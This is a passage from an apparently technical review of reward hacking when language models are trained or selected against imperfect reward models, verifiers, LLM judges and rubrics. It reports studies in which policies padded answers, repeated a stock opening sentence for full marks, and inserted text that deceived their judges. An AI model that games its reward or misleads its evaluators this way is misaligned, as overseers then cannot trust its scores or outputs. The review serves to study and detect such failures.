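| 0.3 | 37.5% | 25.5% | 1.3% | 35.6% | 63% | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 31% | 1.35 | 0.00 |

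Optimising against the reward model improves responses at first, then makes them worse. Light optimisation mostly removes plain wrong responses, which the reward model scores correctly. Once those are gone, further optimisation mostly shifts probability to padded wrong responses. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

The reward model starts with an AUROC of 0.80, close to the within-group average of 0.79 that Tao and colleagues measured for AceMath-7B-RM. By the last row its AUROC is nearly zero, although none of its scores has changed, because the policy has stopped producing the wrong responses that the reward model scored below correct ones.

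The turning point follows a simple rule. If *a* is the accuracy, then as 1/β increases,

$$\frac{da}{d(1/\beta)} = a(1-a)\,\big(\text{mean score of correct responses} - \text{mean score of wrong responses}\big)$$

The two means are 1.06 and 0.28 under the reference model. When β is 0.5 they are 1.09 and 1.13, so accuracy has just passed its peak.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and fall in true reward for best-of-N and related sampling methods, and calls the turning point the hacking threshold. It says the true reward may instead improve throughout, worsen from the start, or fall before it rises.

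Updating the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-R1*, weakens the penalty. If each stage of training reached its optimum before the next update, *k* stages would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the same as using one stage with β divided by *k*. In the example, ten stages with β at 1 would end at 31% accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network cannot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β tends to drive training towards a few high-reward responses. The KL penalty may then fail to preserve the variety of the reference model's responses.

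### What decides the damage

Changing the example shows three influences on how much harm an error does. The amount of optimisation is one, as the table shows.

The direction of the error also matters. Suppose the reward model scored both kinds of padded response at 0, so that it under-scored the correct ones instead of over-scoring the wrong ones. With β at 0.1, accuracy would exceed 99.9%, because the policy would lose one valid way of writing but could still earn reward with another. Under-scoring is more dangerous when it affects every correct response to a prompt, because wrong responses can then score highest. Over-scoring is harmless if correct responses still score higher than wrong ones. If padded wrong responses scored 0.9 instead of 1.4, they would still be heavily over-scored, but accuracy would rise towards 100%.

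The third influence is whether the policy can reach the over-scored behaviour. Suppose only one reference response in a million were wrong-padded, and the share of wrong-plain responses rose to compensate. With β at 0.1, accuracy would be above 99.9%. With β at 0.001, the weight in *DeepSeek-R1*, the formula would again put almost all the probability on wrong-padded responses. But training can only reinforce responses it samples, and a run might never sample a wrong-padded one.

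Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the response or the prompt, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error by producing the keyword, but random errors have no such feature for it to learn.

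For a verifier that returns 1 or 0 with random errors, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \text{false-positive rate} + J \times \text{correctness}, \qquad J = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

where correctness is 1 or 0. Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, leaving a signal weaker by a factor of *J*. If *J* is positive, training still moves towards correct answers on average. If *J* is zero it has no direction, and if *J* is negative it moves towards wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM with a threshold of 1 had a *J* of 0.45 on HardVerify_Math, so purely random errors at those rates would slow learning rather than reverse it.

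In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this on programming problems. They sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of responses, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the true one. With *p* at 20%, Qwen3-8B's average validation reward stayed within one point of the 0.890 it reached with correct rewards, although the confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points. Inverting the results for individual responses did more harm. With 10% of them inverted, the best reward was 0.864 instead of 0.900.

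The amount of reward error that training can tolerate depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped.

These results do not carry over directly to a learned reward model. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. A scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors can still behave like noise if they follow no pattern a policy could learn, but an error tied to padding or a stock phrase would not average out.

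In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built systematic errors into an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the exact checker. False negatives mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen policy learned to reply in Chinese and then improved.

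False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy rose but levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The policy wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to sound solutions, and so unlearned the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a trigger appears at the start of training and to its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing it would earn from the exact checker. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative. If it was positive, they led to a plateau, because the policy kept some of the useful behaviour that accompanied them. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

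The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training went. In one test the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true sum, and training levelled off. When it accepted such wrong answers only on one side of the true sum, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

### Over-scoring measured against an exact answer

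*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where researchers could compute the true quality of each response, which they cannot do in most experiments. The task was based on the access rules that computer systems use to allow or block an action, given features such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model being trained had to explain these decisions by citing features, and its true score was highest when it cited the features that mattered and no others. With ten features there were 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

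The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers, each with one flaw. Before training, they audited the verifiers on texts whose true scores they knew. They measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two texts, with a tie counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic").

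The policy had 4 billion parameters and a true score of 0.731 before training, which lasted 150 steps. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency | Ignores needless extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | Counts only the relevant features cited | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
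| Outcome only | Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 | Almost no signal |
| Noise | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted signal |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023 or 0.042, by rule | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | No clear harm |

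In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on unseen access rules while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision, and the verifier could not penalise the other five. The recall-only verifier used a different formula but led to the same behaviour.

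The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error but did less damage, because it soon gave every response full marks, which left all advantages at zero in 137 of the 150 steps. Training against the judge did no measurable harm in the single run, although the judge had seemed risky beforehand because it scored the starting policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. It still ranked those explanations fairly well.

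Across the 13 runs with degraded verifiers, the researchers summarised the loss of true score relative to exact training as

$$\text{damage} \approx k \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with a signal}$$

with *k* about 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the same amount of misordering, over-scoring therefore did 2.3 times as much damage. The researchers fitted this formula after these runs had finished, so the close fit is not a successful prediction.

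The result replicated only in part. Ten further sufficiency runs, with new software and varied models and settings, all showed positive damage, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original 0.218. The team tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of misordering, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

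The setting is also narrow. No policy had more than 4 billion parameters, several verifiers had only one run, and every task involved explaining access rules. The team also trained on 14 real sets of rules, but the task was too easy to provide much signal, and no damage there was distinguishable from zero. The study supports auditing a reward model's ranking and direction of error before training, but its coefficients cannot predict damage in other settings.

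### When reward rises as correctness falls

An error can also spread when the wrong response scores no higher than the right one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and gives all of them a reward of 1. Let *p* be the share of responses it accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. The share of responses that are correct is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls when

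$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses make up more of the accepted ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. For example, if *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, reward increases by 20 points but correctness drops from 42% to 40%. Moya and colleagues prove that under exact gradient ascent, reward must be rising at any moment when correctness is falling.

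Their simplest case has one correct response, one accepted wrong response and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score inside the policy. If the first two have probabilities $p_G$ and $p_H$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

Training makes whichever accepted response is already more common even more likely relative to the other. The optimum under a KL penalty would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, because equal rewards multiply both by the same factor, so the amplification here comes from the path that training takes. In larger policies, which response gains also depends on which responses share features, and shared features can work against the wrong responses.

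In simulations with exact gradients, the policy started with two-thirds of its responses accepted. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong, correctness rose. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. The policy started from a mixture of 30% correct demonstrations, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

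This collapse looks the same as success in the training record, because the verifier returns 1 both for correct responses and for wrong ones it accepts. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, correctness reached 95.2%. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but the planted hint made the faulty behaviour unusually easy to find.

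### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. The programming benchmark MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps with no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criterion for harm before the runs began.

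Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with only the original tests than with the extra tests added. On tasks outside the training set, policies trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5.

About 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share hardly changed during training. An audit of all 2,821 failures found that 47.6% of the programs were wrong and that the extra tests were at fault in many of the other cases. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so Zhang concludes that the original tests selected existing mistakes without teaching the policy to exploit them. Two other small models produced similar patterns and showed no growth in exploitation over 800 steps, although a moderate rise in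 one of them could have gone undetected.

These errors probably stayed contained because each was specific to one task. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, copying the hint earned reward on every prompt. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

A scalar reward model can push training toward wrong answers more strongly than either kind of faulty test. When a right and a wrong program both passed the tests, they got the same reward, so the rewards within a group didn't favour the wrong one. If a reward model scores padded wrong answers above plain correct ones, it favours the wrong answer in every group that contains both, and the policy can pad its answer to any prompt.

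## What has happened when policies were trained against these scores?

Tao and colleagues ran the most direct test of an outcome-trained reward model as a training signal. They trained a policy on each of four sets of mathematics problems, using only AceMath-7B-RM's scores as the reward. The table shows the reward model's mean score during training and the policy's accuracy on MATH500, as judged by a rule-based verifier.

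| Training problems | Mean score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, easy to verify | Moderate rise | Steady at about 75% to 78% |
| OpenMathReasoning, easy to verify | Gradual rise | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| OpenMathReasoning, hard to verify | From below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
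| OpenMathReasoning, a mixture of both | Steady rise past 35 | About 80% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |

Tao and colleagues do not name the policy used in this test, but it was almost certainly Qwen3-4B-Base, because their other policy, OctoThinker-8B, never exceeded 65.2% on MATH500. The Qwen policy solved 69.1% of MATH500 before reinforcement learning, so training on hard-to-verify problems made it lose an ability it already had. MATH500 answers have familiar forms, so the loss also extended well beyond the kind of problem that caused it.

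In the failed run, the scores went outside the range in which Tao and colleagues had tested the reward model. On HardVerify_Math, 79% of responses that scored 7 or more were correct. During the run, the mean score passed 40 while the policy got almost every MATH500 problem wrong. The scores and the accuracy were measured on different problems, but most of the high-scoring responses were probably wrong too. If so, this is an example of *drift*, a change in what a given score means as responses move away from the reward model's training data.

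Tao and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but they publish no responses from the failed runs. The policy may have padded its solutions or stopped giving readable final answers, so its near-zero accuracy doesn't prove that it could no longer do the mathematics.

Difficulty may explain the difference between the problem sets. If the policy rarely solved the hard-to-verify problems, training had few correct responses to reinforce, and most differences in score were between wrong responses. On easy problems, a correct solution remained a good way to earn a high score. But the hard-to-verify set combines difficulty with unusual formats, so the test cannot show which caused the collapse.

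The Qwen3-4B-Base runs also had no KL penalty. Tao and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 for OctoThinker-8B, but published no training curves for that model. Even that weight would have given the Qwen runs little protection, because one unit of reward would offset 1,000 units of KL divergence. They did not test whether a much larger penalty would have prevented the collapse.

### Which checkpoint did the main results use?

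Tao and colleagues' main results seem to contradict this test. They report 79.6% accuracy on MATH500 for the Qwen policy trained with the same reward model on hard-to-verify problems. They do not say in the paper which checkpoint they evaluated or how they chose it. The simplest explanation is that they evaluated a checkpoint from before the collapse.

The figure is also doubtful because the results for hard-to-verify and mixed training are identical on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks (79.6%, 58.8%, 39.9% and 42.1%) but differ on the two hard-to-verify ones. Two separate runs would almost never match on all four, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. The 79.6% is slightly closer to the mixed run, which reached about 80%, than to the hard-to-verify run, which was at about 75% at step 50.

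If the published figures come from early checkpoints, training on the scores was useful before it became harmful. Among policies trained on hard-to-verify problems, the one that used the reward model's scores averaged 55.1% on the easy-to-verify benchmarks, compared with 47.4% for the one that used a rule-based verifier. But the mean score rose throughout the run, so a developer needs problems with known answers to stop such a run in time.

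### Process reward models as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues saw reward and accuracy diverge with each of two process reward models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, and the only reward was the process reward model's score for the whole solution. That score was the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to locate the first wrong step.

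With the Skywork model, the mean reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is high. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' failed run had collapsed to similar openings. Here the weakness is in the design of the reward, which penalises mistakes but doesn't require progress towards an answer.

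Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions rephrased | 0.472 |

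Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, so the team attributes 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but not necessarily because the mathematics improved. Accuracy barely rose during training, so the policy may have learned to write more elaborate arguments that were still wrong.

When the same team rephrased existing solutions, the mean score fell by only 0.02. One explanation is that the policy had learned during training to use particular wordings that the reward model overrated, and rephrasing removed them, whereas existing solutions seldom contain them. If so, a reward model can pass a test of sensitivity to style before training and still have a stylistic weakness that a policy can find.

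However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was also much easier to fool with added strings of tokens, and it may simply be more sensitive to rephrasing. Tiwari and colleagues could have checked this by rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the smaller model, but they don't report doing so.

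The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems, and even a perfect verifier would have found few correct solutions to reward. The team did not compare the results with those from a final-answer check, which would have shown how much accuracy could have improved. The stronger evidence is that the Skywork model gave high scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong, and the Qwen model gave full marks to a response with no solution in it. Tao and colleagues' experiment complements this one because their policy began with considerable ability and lost it.

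### Judges trained on another model's opinions

Developers often use a language model as the judge on tasks with no right answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave a score immediately with judges that reasoned in writing first. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The team then trained a policy using each small judge's scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, score the policy's responses to 1,000 other requests.

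These judges were trained on another model's assessments of overall quality, whereas AceMath-RM was trained on whether final answers were correct. The judges' failures show what can go wrong even when a reward model is trained on the same kind of task it later scores, but not how badly an outcome-trained reward model would do on the same requests.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Giving that judge a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policy still exploited it.

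Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges received increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The scores rose slowly for most of the training, but much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy avoided doing what the user asked and added text that misled its judges about the quality of the response.

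The deception also worked on another judge and another benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the deception, but the model still failed to detect it. Policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depended on the starting policy as well as the judge.

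How closely a judge agreed with the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, on existing responses did not predict how well gpt-oss-120b would score policies trained with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9), but policies trained with the non-reasoning judge received much lower final scores from gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first teaching them to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the policies again earned high scores only from the judge used in training. Judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b may therefore have picked up some of its weaknesses along with its judgement.

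### When the reward is a list of criteria

A *rubric* divides quality into criteria written for a particular prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain side effect. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions in this way. A language model decided whether a response met each criterion *k*, with $g_k$ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. With weights $w_k$, the reward was

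$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The models that applied the rubrics had no special training on checked answers. The team used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy for each pairing of verifier and subject. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policies' responses but was not used in training.

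Every 25 steps, the team measured how many of the verifier's newly accepted criteria were rejected by all three panel members. The table compares the two verifiers, with panel agreement and false positives given as shares of all criteria, measured on the untrained policy's responses.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
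| False positives, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| False positives, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier's reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score for the same policies improved much less and then levelled off. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about one medical criterion in ten, but by the end about two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. Some of this increase may have occurred because the policy satisfied the easier criteria first, leaving fewer real improvements among the later credits. The plateau in the panel's score is therefore clearer evidence that the rising reward had stopped reflecting better answers.

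Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36.0% went to responses that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% to responses that left the required content unstated, and 29.4% to responses that made a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. The proportions also barely changed during training, so the policies mostly exploited the same kinds of error more often instead of finding new ones.

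A better verifier did not fix everything, because the rubrics left out much of what makes a response good. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. When they judged quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

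In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including particular content, and only 8.6% went to criteria about truth or things to avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score a lot by adding material, with little penalty for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link between this weighting and the policy's behavior is only correlational, since they did not retrain the policy with reweighted rubrics.

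### When another model measures success

A rule-based verifier showed that Tao and colleagues' policy had collapsed. No such check exists for creative writing or open-ended advice, so researchers usually use a second, stronger model to judge whether training improved the policy. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the reward model, a policy that exploits those mistakes will appear to have improved.

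*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, though it notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth. A policy that fools both judges equally leaves no gap. By this measure alone, Liu and colleagues' deceptive Llama policy would have looked like a success, because the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both gave it high scores. The researchers found the deception by reading the responses.

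In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that judges trained on AI feedback inherit the blind spots of the model that supplied it. Shared training is a plausible source of the errors in Liu and colleagues' study, which used gpt-oss-120b both to train the small judges and to assess the result. GPT-4.1 was a separate judge, but OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b, so the Arena-Hard result is limited evidence about judges from other companies.

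Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from three companies and counting a credit as wrong only when all three rejected it. This makes their error rates conservative, because an error is not counted if even one panel member shared it. Individual panel members also agreed with human medical and science experts about as well as the humans agreed with each other. These checks do not rule out errors shared by the whole panel and the verifiers. The panel also reached opposite conclusions with and without rubrics, which adds to the uncertainty.

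HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, provided a more independent check. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still rising. But HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to criteria about what a response contains, so although it can confirm that the weak verifier was harmful, it is a poor test of whether rubrics reward too much added material.

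Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the team compares the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those responses without the rubric, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$, and with it, $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}})$$

As Δ approaches zero, the policy behaves more as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't. In all four runs, Δ followed the panel's score closely (correlations from 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so it could help developers decide when to stop training. However, the team validated Δ against the panel, so the close fit does not show that Δ would reveal an error the panel shares. Δ also can't reveal a fault that the rubric omits.

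*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a judge so that researchers can observe when a policy starts to exploit them and when the reward diverges from quality. Researchers can then test detection methods on errors they understand, but this does not reveal which unknown errors an ordinary judge has.

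Questions with right answers provide the clearest evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the training reward rose while accuracy on 320 other questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the policy got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only four right that it had previously gotten wrong. Its responses also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a judge that rewarded those features could easily have reported an improvement.

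A written explanation can make a model's verdict easier to inspect, but the model can still miss an error after writing out the relevant facts. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives the example of a word problem in which a girl is paid only for lawns she mows after the first four. The checking model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted pay for every lawn.

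Even Tao and colleagues' results on hard-to-verify benchmarks depend on a model's judgement, because they had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues had fooled GPT-4o in that role in their tests. Tao and colleagues list noisy verdicts and sensitivity to the judge's prompt among their study's limitations.

### Best-of-N selection

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and used reward models trained on outcomes to choose among solutions. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved as the number of solutions grew to 400, then declined. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the reward model. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

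According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the turning point depends on the highest scores that right and wrong responses can reach. Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The wrong responses' scores are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A correct response then outscores a wrong one 81% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8 responses gives a correct one about 72% of the time, but this falls to 60% with 32 responses and 39% with 128, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare wrong responses with an extremely high score.

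The paper proposes estimating the turning point without correctness labels, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses. The assumption that correct responses score higher on average could fail on the problems where the reward model is least reliable.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave many reward models the same pool of solutions and measured accuracy as N increased from 32 to 128. The table gives the results at N = 32 and N = 128 for six of the models.

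| Reward model | MATH500, N = 32 | MATH500, N = 128 | GSM8K, N = 32 | GSM8K, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.2% | 70.2% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-PRM | 61.6% | 65.6% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.6% | 55.4% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 45.6% | 46.6% | 77.9% | 73.4% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 38.8% | 33.8% | 70.0% | 62.5% |

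Having more solutions to choose from helped some reward models and harmed others. EurusPRM-Stage1 became steadily worse on both benchmarks as the pool of solutions grew. Other results in the paper imply that a policy's first attempts solved about 47% of MATH500 and 81% of GSM8K. If the same policy wrote the pool, choosing at random would have worked better than using EurusPRM-Stage1. The best result on MATH500 came from the team's own generative reward model, which reasons in several rounds and can run code to check calculations.

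Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did well here, although Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited the same reward model within 100 steps of training. The two results are compatible. In best-of-N, the chance of selecting any particular response is at most N times its probability in a single sample. With N at 128, a response that the policy writes once in a million attempts has at most a 0.0128% chance of being selected, however high its score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can make the response more common in the next round of sampling.

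Selection can still contaminate later training if developers use the chosen responses as examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that a solution that passes a verifier only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and a share ε of the wrong ones. If one solution in N passes overall, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is

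$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(N-1)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions, 9% of the solutions it accepts are wrong when it accepts one in 10, but 49% are wrong when it accepts only one in 50. Sampling more heavily on hard problems, where fewer solutions pass, can therefore add many wrong solutions to the training data.

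## Can bounding or rescaling the scores remove the bias?

The remedy that takes the least work is to change the reward model's scores before the policy trains on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. The table shows how five common operations change the scores in a group of four responses that start at 6, 2, 1 and −1.

| Operation | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 4, 0, −1, −3 | Shifts the scores and keeps every gap |
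| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 2.35, 0.78, 0.39, −0.39 | Shrinks or stretches every gap by the same factor |
| Clip at 2 | 2, 2, 1, −1 | Removes gaps above the ceiling |
| Apply the sigmoid σ | 0.998, 0.881, 0.731, 0.269 | Shrinks every gap, most of all between extreme scores |
| Replace scores by evenly spaced ranks | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | Keeps the order and makes all gaps equal |

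None of the five operations can move a lower-scored response above a higher-scored one. Clipping can make two different scores equal, and the other four keep the order. If a reward model ranks a wrong response first, these operations can at most reduce the mistake's effect.

### Best-of-N depends only on the order

A strictly increasing function gives the highest output to the highest input, so applying one to the scores leaves every best-of-N choice unchanged. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the formula behind this. Let *C*(*y*) be the share of the policy's responses that score below *y*. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns *y* with probability

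$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}(y) = N\,\pi(y)\,C(y)^{N-1}$$

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change *C*, so it doesn't change the result. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, and its objective also depends only on the ranking of the scores.

Clipping is the exception because it creates ties. In the earlier example with four kinds of response, wrong, padded responses made up 10% of the reference model's output and had the highest score, 1.4. With 32 samples, best-of-N would pick one of them about 97% of the time. If we clipped scores at 1.0 and broke ties at random, it would pick a correct response 83% of the time.

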